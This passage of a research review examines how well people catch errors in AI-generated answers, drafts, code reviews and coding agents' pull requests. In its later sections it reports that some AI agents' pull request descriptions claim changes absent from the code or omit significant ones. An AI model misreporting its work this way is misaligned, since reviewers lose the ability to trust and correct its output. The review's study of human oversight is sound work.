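People did best with medium-length answers, but this is weak evidence that medium length helps. Friedman and colleagues sorted existing answers of 42 to 150 words into thirds by length, rather than writing the same answer at three lengths. With only seven wrong answers, each third had two or three, so one unusually obvious contradiction could have produced the medium group's better result. The confidence intervals also overlap. Even the "long" answers were no longer than a substantial paragraph, so the result is little help in deciding whether to cut a 6,000-word report to 3,000 words.

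The low detection rates are more striking than the differences between them. At best, people missed about half of the wrong conclusions, even though the evidence against each one was in the text right above it. With short answers, they flagged wrong ones no more often than correct ones. Some participants noticed what one called "a switch at the end", but people generally accepted the conclusion. Friedman and colleagues suggest, but did not test, separating the conclusion from the steps so that inconsistencies stand out.

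Longer explanations can also make people trust answers more without helping them tell likely correct answers from incorrect ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports this effect among participants who judged answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, two much older models.

### Errors that require a rule

How often people catch an error may depend more on the kind of error than on the format. The best evidence comes from *Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Beck, Eckman and colleagues at LMU Munich and the University of Maryland. They showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it, which participants were told an AI system had extracted from the table. They had to accept the figure or flag it as wrong. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes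 language models had made on the same task.

| Kind of error | Share that participants caught |
|---|---|
| A wrong digit | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

People could catch a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but to catch an error of the last kind they had to understand a rule, such as one about whether a figure covers the whole company, and apply it to the table. The rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. In another case, the AI's figure was correct, but to see why, people had to understand the difference between two ways of measuring emissions. Only 21% judged it correctly, and the rest raised a false alarm.

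The 31% probably comes from a single table, since participants' scores came from seven tables and only four of those contained errors, so it may be far too low or too high for conceptual errors in general. But a gap of about 50 points is larger than any gap between formats in these experiments on detection, and it is worrying because the rule that merged couples' customer accounts is a conceptual error. All the numbers in the agent's report are right, so an employee who checks them against the database will find nothing wrong.

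Beck and colleagues varied the review form but not the layout of the tables. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged a figure. They missed more errors than the other participants but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was similar (68% against 66%). Many review systems also make rejecting more work than approving, by requiring an explanation for a rejection but only one click for an approval. Removing that extra work should help reviewers catch more errors, but also lead to more false alarms.

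A bonus of only £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Neither did whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, which is some evidence that early impressions of an AI system don't anchor later judgements of it. Participants' existing attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptics caught more errors than those who liked AI, and were more accurate overall even though they also flagged more correct figures as wrong.

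### AI polish

Atlassian, a workplace software company, tested whether smooth writing hides flaws. It recruited 950 full-time office workers and analysed 903 responses after removing suspicious ones. Each person reviewed one version of a colleague's draft proposal for reducing IT support requests. The proposal had two serious flaws. It included a self-help website but no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of the number of support requests.

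One group read rough notes. Another read a version that AI had polished by fixing the grammar, adding formatting and using more businesslike words. A third read the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

Readers of the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely than readers of the rough notes to flag one flaw and 15% less likely to flag the other. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback and 2.5 times as likely to rate the draft as highly finalised. Atlassian reports that the label and the request for feedback almost entirely removed the effect.

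These percentages are relative, and Atlassian does not publish the detection rates behind them. If half of the first group caught a flaw, a 22% reduction means 39% of the second group did, a drop of 11 points. If only a tenth of the first group caught it, the drop is about two points. All three versions were flawed, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. Polish may therefore have made people less critical in general rather than worse at finding real problems. A language model coded people's written answers for whether they had spotted a flaw, and Atlassian doesn't say how accurate it was.

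Reviewers spent 62% more time on the polished draft and read it more slowly, so haste is unlikely to explain why they missed flaws in it. The label suggests a better explanation, that people criticise a document less when they think it is finished. But the request for feedback came with the label, so it may also have contributed to the effect. Atlassian also found that polish had little effect on managers or on workers aged 46 and over, while detection fell steeply among people under 30 and entry-level staff. That is plausible, but the company gives no figures for it.

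*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) points to a different cause, readability. Academic authors in that experiment made far fewer edits to AI-written abstracts, mainly because the text was easier to read. Fewer edits don't necessarily mean they missed errors, since a well-written abstract needs less editing. In Atlassian's study the AI version was slower to read, so readability can't explain why readers missed its flaws.

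An agent's report usually looks finished. It would be easy to add a line saying that nobody has checked the agent's choices yet and asking the employee to look for problems. Atlassian's result gives some reason to try this, but the line could soon lose its effect if it appears on every report.

### Whether people prefer formats that hide errors

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured layouts even though plain steps work better, but their results support this only weakly. When students named the most helpful layout overall, 13 of the 50 chose the plan and 11 chose plain steps, so two changed votes would have reversed the order. If the conclusion is right, it would be a serious problem for any company that chooses a format by asking its reviewers or trains models on their preferences.

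Students rated plain steps highest on average for whether they would rely on the reasoning (4.04 out of 5, against 3.88 for the plan) and for how easy it was to understand (4.12 against 3.62). Plain steps also received the most votes for making errors easy to detect. Preference and performance differed most clearly for the layout with smaller questions, which 16 students picked as best for judging a solution critically, compared with six for plain steps. That layout produced more false alarms, but only by five to two, and students located errors in it almost as well as in plain steps.

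The strongest evidence against a general conflict comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 125 people to one of four interfaces for checking solutions to school mathematics problems. One showed ordinary text. The other three let people move through the solution interactively, as text, as lines of simple code, or as a graph with a point for each quantity and lines showing how one quantity leads to the next.

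| Interface | Error detection rate | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

People preferred the graph and were also fastest and most accurate with it, so in this case asking them what they liked would have led a designer to the right choice. The graph cut the miss rate from 26.5% to 14.4%.

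Zhou and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison than Lim and colleagues in one respect, because all four formats presented the same reasoning steps. But the interactive versions also added a problem summary and matching colours for each quantity, so structure may not explain all of their benefit. Nine-tenths of the solutions in the pool contained an error, so an interface that merely made people suspicious would also have scored well.

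The two experiments may have had different results because they tested different kinds of structure. A plan adds text that the reader has to compare with the solution. The graph shows where each number came from, so the reader doesn't have to work that out. If so, a layout should help when it makes a particular check easier and do little when it only makes the reasoning look organised. Another approach is to train models to write solutions that people can check easily.

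The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that features which make an answer look well supported can raise confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether or not they were correct, and made them less likely to ask a follow-up question. When the model was wrong, people who saw an explanation answered 17% of questions correctly, fewer than those who saw the answer alone. The claim also fits the findings that longer explanations increased confidence, polished drafts received softer reviews, and students with highlighted reasoning accepted more wrong answers.

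Explanations do not always change people's confidence or their reliance on AI advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people received AI advice with one of two kinds of explanation or with none. All three groups had similar average confidence, between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and reported relying on the system to a similar extent. Participants were only slightly less confident when the advice was wrong, with averages of 5.59 to 5.76, than when it was right, with averages of 5.80 to 5.86. A reviewer's confidence would therefore have been a poor guide to which answers needed checking, with or without an explanation.

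## Controlled experiments in code review

A code review starts when a programmer submits a pull request. The review tool lists the changed files, usually in alphabetical order, and shows each file's old and new versions side by side. The reviewer comments on particular lines, the programmer revises the code, and they repeat this until the reviewer approves or rejects the change. Researchers can plant a defect in the change, ask programmers to review it as they would at work, and count how many comment on the line with the defect. Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues report in *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review* that reviewers often have limited time, so their job is much like that of the employee with the agent's report.

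### The file at the end of the list

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub for *First Come First Served* (2022). Of these, 26,685 had review comments from people. Among those with up to ten files, the first files drew the most comments and the last drew the fewest. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022), a blog post about the study, puts the drop at around 16% for each successive file. At that rate, the fifth file gets about half as many comments as the first.

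Alphabetical order could produce this pattern by accident, since test files, for example, tend to come late in the alphabet and attract fewer comments. Fregnan and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that accounted for test files, the number of lines changed and the number of people commenting. They still estimated that a file's odds of receiving any comment were about a quarter lower if it came last of five than if it came first. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) found the same pattern in 51,566 reviews from a single large project, though the correlation was weak.

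Comment counts are a poor substitute for defects found, since a late file may draw fewer comments because less is wrong with it. Fregnan and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which 106 people, 72 of them software developers, reviewed a change of five files, each about 50 lines long. The first file contained one defect and the last contained another, and these two files were swapped for about half of the participants. None of the participants knew about the defects beforehand.

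One defect was in a discount rule. According to a comment above the code, customers at levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code tested for `membershipLevel > 2`, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other defect was in a list of shipping costs by country. Each entry has to end with `break`, but the UK entry lacked one, so the program continued into the default entry and doubled the UK price.

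| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues describe the result for the discount rule as 64% lower odds, which is easy to misread as a 64% lower chance. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 60% of reviewers find a defect at the top of the list, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Reducing these by 64% gives 0.36 × 1.5 = 0.54, or a detection rate of 0.54/1.54, about 35%, at the bottom. That is a drop of 25 percentage points. If 90% found the defect at the top, the same reduction in odds would leave 76% finding it at the bottom.

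Participants kept the first file on the screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. When asked about the discount defect, 73% disagreed that its position had affected whether they found it. In a later survey, however, *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), 64% of developers worried that the default file order might make them miss bugs.

The difference for the missing `break` was not statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this defect takes less thought to find. Reviewers can recognize a missing `break` as a familiar pattern without understanding the program. To find the discount defect, they have to read the note, work out what the code does and notice that the two disagree. One participant who missed it said that "there was not anything obviously wrong with the code". If reviewers tire or settle for a good-enough check as they go down the list, they should start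 missing the harder defect first.

But position could have the same moderate effect on both defects. Detection of the missing `break` also fell, by 9 points, and the gap between that and the 25-point fall is only about 1.2 times its standard error, too small to establish that the effects differ. The effect may also be smaller in real projects, since *Does Order Matter?* (2026) found only modest links between file position and latent bugs.

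The email rule in the customer database resembles the discount defect because it looks fine until the employee compares it with how customers use email.

### Starting from an existing review

Some reviewers now open a change and find an AI model's comments already there. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how such comments affect reviewers. They planted 48 issues, ranging from duplicated code to faulty logic, in six small programs, each written in two programming languages. Twenty-nine professional developers carried out 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions.

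In one condition, participants started without a review. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4, and could edit it, delete parts or add to it. In the last, they started from a review that correctly listed every planted issue. The researchers had written this review themselves and had ChatGPT reword it, but they told participants it was generated automatically.

| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
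|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| All issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines with comments, over all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Median time | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |

Participants kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT supplied. Their reviews were longer but identified no more of the planted issues, and most of what ChatGPT added was minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the issues ChatGPT added an average of 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones. ChatGPT also missed some serious bugs, including one where a program used base 8 instead of base 16 to write hexadecimal numbers.

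ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so participants added little to them. If they kept all of that 42%, they needed to find only about 14% of the issues ChatGPT had missed to reach 50%. People who started from nothing found half of all the issues. (This mixes an average with a median, so the 14% is rough.)

Tufano and colleagues think the supplied review biased people towards the lines it flagged. Comments covered fewer distinct lines, which supports this, but the result could also be explained by overlap between the issues ChatGPT found and those people would have found anyway. Perhaps ChatGPT found the easy issues and missed the hard ones. If the overlap were complete, the final reviews would contain 50% of the issues even if participants searched the rest of the code as carefully as unaided reviewers. Checking how often unaided reviewers found the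 issues ChatGPT missed would help separate the two explanations.

The experiment was also small. In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on detection is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is wide. If reviewers find 50% of issues on their own, they could find anywhere from about 33% to 66% with ChatGPT's review.

The complete review raised detection because participants kept nearly everything in it. All its comments were correct, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have rejected false ones. Even this ideal review didn't save time, probably because participants still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

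GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would find more of the planted issues. That would improve the final review, but it would not make people more likely to find what the model missed.

An earlier experiment gives a more favourable picture of existing comments. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) gave 85 developers a change with three bugs, two of one kind and one of another. About half also saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers expected the comment to help developers find the other similar bug but distract them from the third.

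In one version of the task, the comment was about a null pointer error, which can crash a program when a function receives nothing where it expects a value. Reviewers seldom check for this in the values passed to a function because they assume another part of the program already has. Of the 21 people who saw the comment, 13 found the other null pointer error, compared with 2 of the 17 who did not see it. Fourteen people in each group found the bug of a different kind, which was 67% of those who saw the comment and 82% of those who didn't. In the other version, the comment was about a kind of bug that reviewers normally look for, and it had no clear effect.

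Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise overlook, without distracting them from others. The reminder effect is well supported, but the absence of distraction is much less certain. The share of reviewers who found a bug the comment didn't mention fell from 82% without the comment to 67% with it. This drop was not statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. If 82% of people find the bug without the comment, the confidence interval allows for anything from about 30% to 90% with it.

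The two experiments may not conflict, because both are compatible with either a moderate loss of attention to the rest of the code or no loss.

If the difference is real, the amount of commentary may explain it. A reviewer who sees a single comment still has to do the whole review. ChatGPT's reviews listed about nine issues on average, so they could seem complete, and participants had to spend time checking them. The comments also differed in what reviewers could learn from them. A reviewer who learns that one function lacks a check for missing values can look for the same fault elsewhere, but a suggestion to add explanatory notes to readable code doesn't help them find serious bugs.

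An experiment could show every reviewer the same correct comment and tell half of them that it came from a full automatic check of the code. If that half found fewer of the other bugs, the cause would be their impression that the code had already been fully checked.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automatic review only after reviewers have submitted their own. The radiologists who diagnosed X-rays before seeing the AI's flags mostly ignored the flags afterwards, which made their diagnoses less accurate. That matters less in code review, because the code's author can respond to both sets of comments even if the reviewer ignores the automatic ones.

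### Telling reviewers what to look for

The null pointer comment worked partly because it told people about a kind of bug they weren't considering, and an instruction can do the same. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people, most of them software engineers, reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. When a database error occurred, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

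One group received no special instructions. The other three were told to look for security problems. Of these three, one also received a general checklist with 22 items, and another received a checklist with 7 items relevant to this code.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated protection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
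| The same, with the general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

This is a large effect for a short instruction. Braz and colleagues report that it made people eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure, too, compares odds rather than detection rates. Among people who got the instruction without a checklist, the detection rate rose about fifteenfold for one flaw and threefold for the other.

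Neither checklist made a significant further difference, although both had items that pointed to the two flaws. Some participants read the checklist only after finishing their review. Others didn't know enough to use it. One had considered MD5 and judged it a good choice, and asking whether the code uses strong encryption won't help a reviewer who wrongly believes it does.

The experiment has two gaps that matter for a company thinking of copying it. Everyone reviewed faulty code, so the experiment could not measure false alarms, and some of the gain may have come from general suspicion. The code also contained no planted bugs unrelated to security, so nobody knows whether people who looked for security problems would have missed more of those. "Check how the agent decided which records belong to the same customer" would probably help the employee far more than "check this carefully", but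 writing an instruction that specific, like the one in the experiment, requires someone to know what kind of error to expect.

Older research on checklists is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite one study in which students using a checklist found more issues and raised half as many false alarms, and several studies that found no difference.

Guided review goes further than a checklist by telling people how to work through the material, for example by following a specific scenario. Porter and Votta found that scenarios helped people find faults in software requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) reports that some later studies confirmed this finding and others contradicted it.

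### Changing the order of the code

Spadini, Palomba and colleagues studied a simpler kind of guidance, starting with the tests. Programmers write tests to run parts of a program and check that they give the right results, so a reviewer can learn from the tests what the program is supposed to do. In the experiment, 92 developers completed more than 150 reviews of changes with planted bugs and maintainability problems, such as misleading names or documentation. Some saw the tests first and others saw the program's main code first. Both groups could switch between the two at any time.

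| Average share found | Tests first | Main code first |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the main code | 28% | 33% |
| Bugs in the tests | 40% | 17% |
| Maintainability problems in the main code | 8% | 21% |
| Maintainability problems in the tests | 18% | 13% |

People who started with the tests found more than twice as many of the bugs in them, but fewer than half as many of the maintainability problems in the main code. No other differences were significant, including the difference in time. Changing the order seems to have shifted people's attention without increasing it.

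That could still be a good tradeoff when a lot depends on the tests. "All 212 tests pass" is reassuring only if the tests cover the cases that matter. An employee who read the tests first might notice that none of them includes two customers with the same email address.

Olewicki, Habchi and Adams (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Code Review Activity Prediction*, tested the effect of first showing reviewers the files most likely to need attention. Twenty-nine experienced developers at a company completed 55 reviews of real five-file changes that their colleagues had already reviewed. Some changes listed the files alphabetically, and others started with the files that had drawn comments or needed revision in the original review. Because the researchers already knew which files these were, they were testing the effect of a tool that could perfectly predict which files need attention.

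The new order raised the average number of comments per review from 2.3 to 2.9, or 23%. Reviewers commented on 23 of 80 files that had caused trouble (29%) with the new order and 18 of 88 (20%) with alphabetical order, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. With the new order they also commented on slightly fewer of the files that had caused no trouble, 20 compared with 26, so it didn't simply make them more likely to criticise. The median review took 11.4 minutes with either order.

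Olewicki and colleagues counted a file as troublesome if anyone had commented on it or revised it, so even the 29% is not a detection rate for bugs. People also comment on and revise files for other reasons, such as a question about what the code does or a breach of the team's coding style.

The new order also drew comments away from the end of the list, where the last two files received 9 comments in total, compared with 25 in alphabetical order. This is harmless if those files are fine, but a real tool would sometimes put a faulty file last, where reviewers are less likely to find a defect like the one in the discount rule. The prediction models that Olewicki and colleagues built typically scored only 40 to 62% on a measure that combines how many troublesome files a model finds with how often its warnings are right. They still moved more of the troublesome files towards the front than alphabetical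 order did, so reordering would probably help on balance. A tool may not even need a model, since *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* found that sorting files by the size of the change also worked better than alphabetical order.

### From code to prose reports

The disadvantage of coming last probably applies to reports as well, because people who skim articles also spend less time on later pages. It could be larger in a long report. Fregnan and colleagues used about 250 lines of code, and their participants spent several minutes on each file, whereas the employee has ten minutes for 6,000 words.

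Specific instructions should also work for reports, because they change what the reader looks for and don't depend on the material being code. The studies of guided review offer some direct support, since software requirements are often written in ordinary prose, but their results were mixed.

Detection rates are less likely to carry over. The correct discount rule was written just above the faulty code, so a careful reviewer had everything they needed to find the defect. The agent's report doesn't mention that couples may share an email address and still need separate accounts. The employee has to know that already and think of it at the right moment, so they may well do worse than the code reviewers. But they could also search the new table itself for accounts that combine two different first names, which would expose the mistake in a minute or two.

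Prose is harder to reorder than code files. A tool can rearrange files because each one makes some sense on its own, though even that can confuse reviewers. In three of the reordered reviews in the experiment by Olewicki and colleagues, participants complained that a file was missing, then found it further down the list. A report's paragraphs depend more on what comes before them, so a tool can't sort them by risk after the agent has written them. The agent would have to write the report in order of risk, perhaps starting with the decisions it made without asking.

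A list of files also lets reviewers jump around easily. In *Not One to Rule Them All*, Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers departed from alphabetical order in 45% of 23,241 pull requests, some by starting with the largest change or with the tests. Clear headings could give report readers some of the same freedom.

None of these experiments varied the description at the top of a pull request, which is the part that most resembles a conclusion-first report.

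## What real pull requests and agents' reports show

In one of the code-review experiments, moving a bug from the first file to the last made reviewers much less likely to find it. Records of real pull requests can show whether something similar happens at work, where nobody has planted a bug and reviewers have other things to do. But researchers have to infer what reviewers missed from comments, approvals and later fixes.

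### File order and later fixes

*Does Order Matter?* covers 330,343 merged, multi-file pull requests from 182 projects. To find bugs that reviewers had missed, the researchers followed each file to the next pull request that changed it. They counted the earlier review as having missed a bug if the later pull request changed the file in a commit whose message contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "crash".

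By this measure, reviewers missed a bug in 56.7% of files at the top of the list and 61.5% of files in 30th place. They missed bugs slightly more often in files further down, which is consistent with the experiment, but the effect is tiny. The average position was 8.95 for files with a missed bug and 8.58 for the others.

The pattern could have causes other than inattention. Only large pull requests have a 30th file, so comparing first files with 30th files partly compares large pull requests with all the rest. Size made a bigger difference than position. The share of files with a missed bug was over 60% in pull requests with two or three files, 35% in those with ten, and over 59% in those with 20 or more. Alphabetical order could also produce the pattern by accident, as it could with comments, and the researchers did not adjust for file complexity or how often people changed a file.

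Reviewers don't always read files in the listed order, either. In the same team's survey of 1,355 developers, *Breaking the Alphabet*, about 42% said they follow the default order, and only 10% considered it the best. Two-thirds wanted tools that group related files or let them choose the order. The 64% reported as worried about missing bugs because of the default order include some who were only unsure.

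The high rates apply only to files that somebody changed again, so they don't mean that more than half of all reviewed files contain bugs. A later "fix" may also correct an older bug or respond to a new requirement.

### Why comments are a poor measure of errors caught

*Does Order Matter?* also estimates that each extra file in a pull request cuts the odds of any one file getting a comment by about 8.7%. Suppose a file in a two-file pull request has a 30% chance of a comment. With 12 files, the odds fall from 0.43 to 0.43 × 0.913¹⁰ = 0.17, which is a chance of about 15%. The reviewer would comment on an average of 0.6 files in the small pull request and 1.8 in the large one. Reviewers may do more work on large changes and still leave more of the code without comment. This estimate is about the number of files, not their order, so it doesn't show that reviewers neglect the end of the list.

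Files that later needed a fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment in the earlier review. The researchers describe this as a gap between attention and effectiveness. Many comments have nothing to do with bugs, and when a file has no comments, the reviewer may have read it closely or skipped it.

However, the 17% doesn't show that comments are useless. Complicated files probably attract more comments and also contain more bugs. Reviewers may also have caught many bugs in those files before merging, which the data doesn't include.

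### Descriptions that do not match the code

The description at the top of a pull request is the summary a reviewer usually reads first. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for descriptions that didn't match the code in 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents. They gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

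s = 0.3a + 0.4b + 0.3c.

Here *a* measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed, *b* whether the kinds of file it mentions actually changed, and *c* whether its wording fits the type of task. The researchers counted a description as mismatched if it scored below 0.61. A description that claims new tests when no test file changed could score zero on *b*. It would then count as mismatched even with full marks on *a* and *c*, which together contribute only 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

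This method marked 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, as mismatched. When the researchers compared it with their own judgements of 600 pull requests, 74% of those it marked were real mismatches, and it found 55% of all real mismatches. If those rates held across the whole dataset, the true share would be about 2.4%. The method can detect only crude mismatches. A description that says a bug is fixed scores well if the right files have changed, whether or not the fix works.

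The researchers also classified 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand. In 45% of them, the description claimed changes that weren't in the code. In 22% it left out significant changes, and in 19% it was generic or placeholder text. A reviewer can catch a false claim by looking for the change in the code, but omissions are harder for people who skim to catch because the description doesn't tell them what to look for.

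Reviewers accepted far fewer of the mismatched pull requests, but most of the gap comes from one agent, GitHub Copilot, which made 234 of the 406. The last row below is calculated from the published figures for each agent.

| Share accepted | Description matched | Description mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| All five agents | 80% | 28% |
| GitHub Copilot | 59% | 3% |
| The other four agents | 82% | 62% |

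Without Copilot, the gap shrinks from 52 points to about 20. Three-quarters of Copilot's mismatches were claims of changes that weren't there. Many may have been failed jobs rather than misleading accounts of finished work, and rejecting an empty pull request doesn't take much skill. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) lists pull requests with no commits among the agent failures that commonly lead to rejection, and notes that Copilot users can quickly reach their request limits. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains any changes and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

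Pull requests with mismatched descriptions were still less likely to be accepted after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the amount of code changed. The mismatches may well put reviewers off, or careless descriptions may come with careless code. Outside Copilot, people still accepted about six in ten of these pull requests. The code may have been good even when its description was wrong, so this figure isn't the rate at which reviewers missed problems.

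Mismatched pull requests that people merged took 55.8 hours to merge on average, compared with 16.0 for the others. A few extreme cases seem to account for much of the difference. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 merged mismatches, which averaged about 34 hours, so the other three must have averaged about five weeks. These times measure how long the pull requests waited to be merged, not how long anyone worked on them.

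### Descriptions that are usually on topic

Two other studies are more favorable to agents. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) measured how closely descriptions matched the code in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. They used models that turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With one model, the average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people, where 1 is the closest match. With another, it was 0.83 for agents and 0.78 for people.

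Looking only at merged pull requests leaves out most of the mismatches Gong and colleagues found. More importantly, a text can be similar in meaning to the code and still be false. For example, "This change fixes the login error" is about the right subject even if the error is still there. When Gong and colleagues tried a similar technique with a different model to find mismatches, it marked 60% of all pull requests. In the sample they had checked by hand, only 8% of those marked were real mismatches.

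Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, assessed commit messages separately from pull request descriptions. Agents' commit messages matched the code better than people's did (0.72 against 0.68), but agents' pull request descriptions matched their commit messages slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88). Agents' typical pull request had one commit and people's had two, so agents' should have been easier to summarise. The difference in descriptions is small, but the description is the part a hurried reviewer reads.

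These results are compatible. Agents' descriptions are usually about the right thing, and a small share are plainly wrong. None of the three studies checked whether a typical description was true.

### How five agents write to reviewers

Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, compared how the same five agents laid out their descriptions in 33,596 pull requests. OpenAI's Codex was the only one that often used headings and lists. The table shows each agent's style and what happened to its pull requests. Comments per pull request are the study's totals of human comments divided by Pham and Ghaleb's counts of pull requests from the same dataset.

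| Agent | Typical description | Comments per pull request | Merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Many headings and lists | 0.2 | 83% | 0.02 hours |
| Cursor | Plain, polite text | 0.8 | 65% | 0.9 hours |
| Claude Code | Long, with emojis | 2.0 | 59% | 2.0 hours |
| Devin | Few headings or lists, standard titles | 1.4 | 54% | 8.9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | Long, with blocks of code | 3.3 | 43% | 13.0 hours |

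Watanabe and colleagues suggest that clear organisation may help reviewers understand a change faster. They call this a correlation, and the table gives good reasons for caution. Half of the Codex pull requests closed within about 72 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read a description, let alone review the code. The developers who asked for these changes may have looked at them before opening the pull requests, or merged them unread. Either way, the headings can't have had much effect on how quickly the pull requests closed.

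Codex also made smaller changes, which are easier to approve. Since style differed mainly between agents, the comparison effectively has five data points, one per agent, and each agent has its own users and typical tasks. Speed isn't evidence of good review, because a layout that led reviewers to approve everything in a minute would also score well in this table.

The tone of comments on a pull request was a poor predictor of whether it was merged. Cursor received the highest share of negative comments but had the second-highest merge rate. Claude Code received the longest comments and the most positive ones, yet people merged only 59% of its pull requests. Watanabe and colleagues note that negative comments are often about presentation rather than the code.

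### What a good description is worth

Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, collected 22 guides from companies and open-source projects on how to describe a pull request. They found eight recommended elements, such as the purpose of the change, an explanation of the code and the order in which to read the files. They then looked for most of these elements in 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects. The data came from a 2019 archive, so people wrote these descriptions before coding agents existed.

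Most elements of a description made a negligible difference to whether and how quickly people merged the change. Explaining the code raised the odds of a merge by 12 to 21%. Saying what kind of feedback the author wanted raised them by 64 to 72%, although only 16% of descriptions did this. If 80% of pull requests would otherwise be merged, that increase in the odds would raise this to about 87%.

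Pull requests that asked for specific feedback also got more comments and slightly longer reviews. This fits the effect that the draft label and request for feedback had in Atlassian's experiment. But authors who ask for particular feedback may be better at working with others, and the researchers could only partly adjust for that. More comments and a higher merge rate also don't show that reviewers caught more errors.

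The researchers left out explanations of why a change was necessary, which may be one of the most useful elements, because the language model they used to detect elements was very bad at recognising such explanations. Guidance on reading order appeared in only 6% of descriptions and had no clear link to merging.

Developers value descriptions more than these results suggest. In a survey that accompanied the study, 60% of the 57 developers with usable answers considered them very or extremely important. This is partly because descriptions remain useful as a record after the review, a benefit that merge rates don't measure.

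### Who bears the cost of checking

An agent can write a fluent pull request description even when no one has understood the code, so the description no longer shows that the author did any work. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about this. Of these, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

The same share, 78%, said that the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common in their projects. When asked what would make them postpone or skip a review, 65% chose a vague or generic AI-written description, the most common answer. About half chose a very large change that the author hadn't split up, and half chose missing tests. One respondent complained that AI could save the author ten minutes but take an hour of the reviewer's time.

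Respondents also said how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it passed its automated tests. For reorganised code meant to behave exactly as before, 52% were likely to accept a person's version and 20% an AI's. The size of the gap is uncertain because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about a human explanation, which may have prompted people to want one.

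*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which also draws on 239 practitioners, reports that most had less initial trust in AI-written pull requests and relied more on their own reasoning than on the tests or explanations in a pull request before approving it. That is the right attitude for a reviewer, but these findings are self-reported. The Codex pull requests that closed in about a minute suggest that practice often differs, though many of these probably never went to an independent reviewer.

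Several respondents to Rahman and colleagues wanted pull requests to include evidence suited to the risk, such as a rehearsal of a database change and a plan for undoing it. A rehearsal might have exposed the merged accounts to the employee with the customer database.

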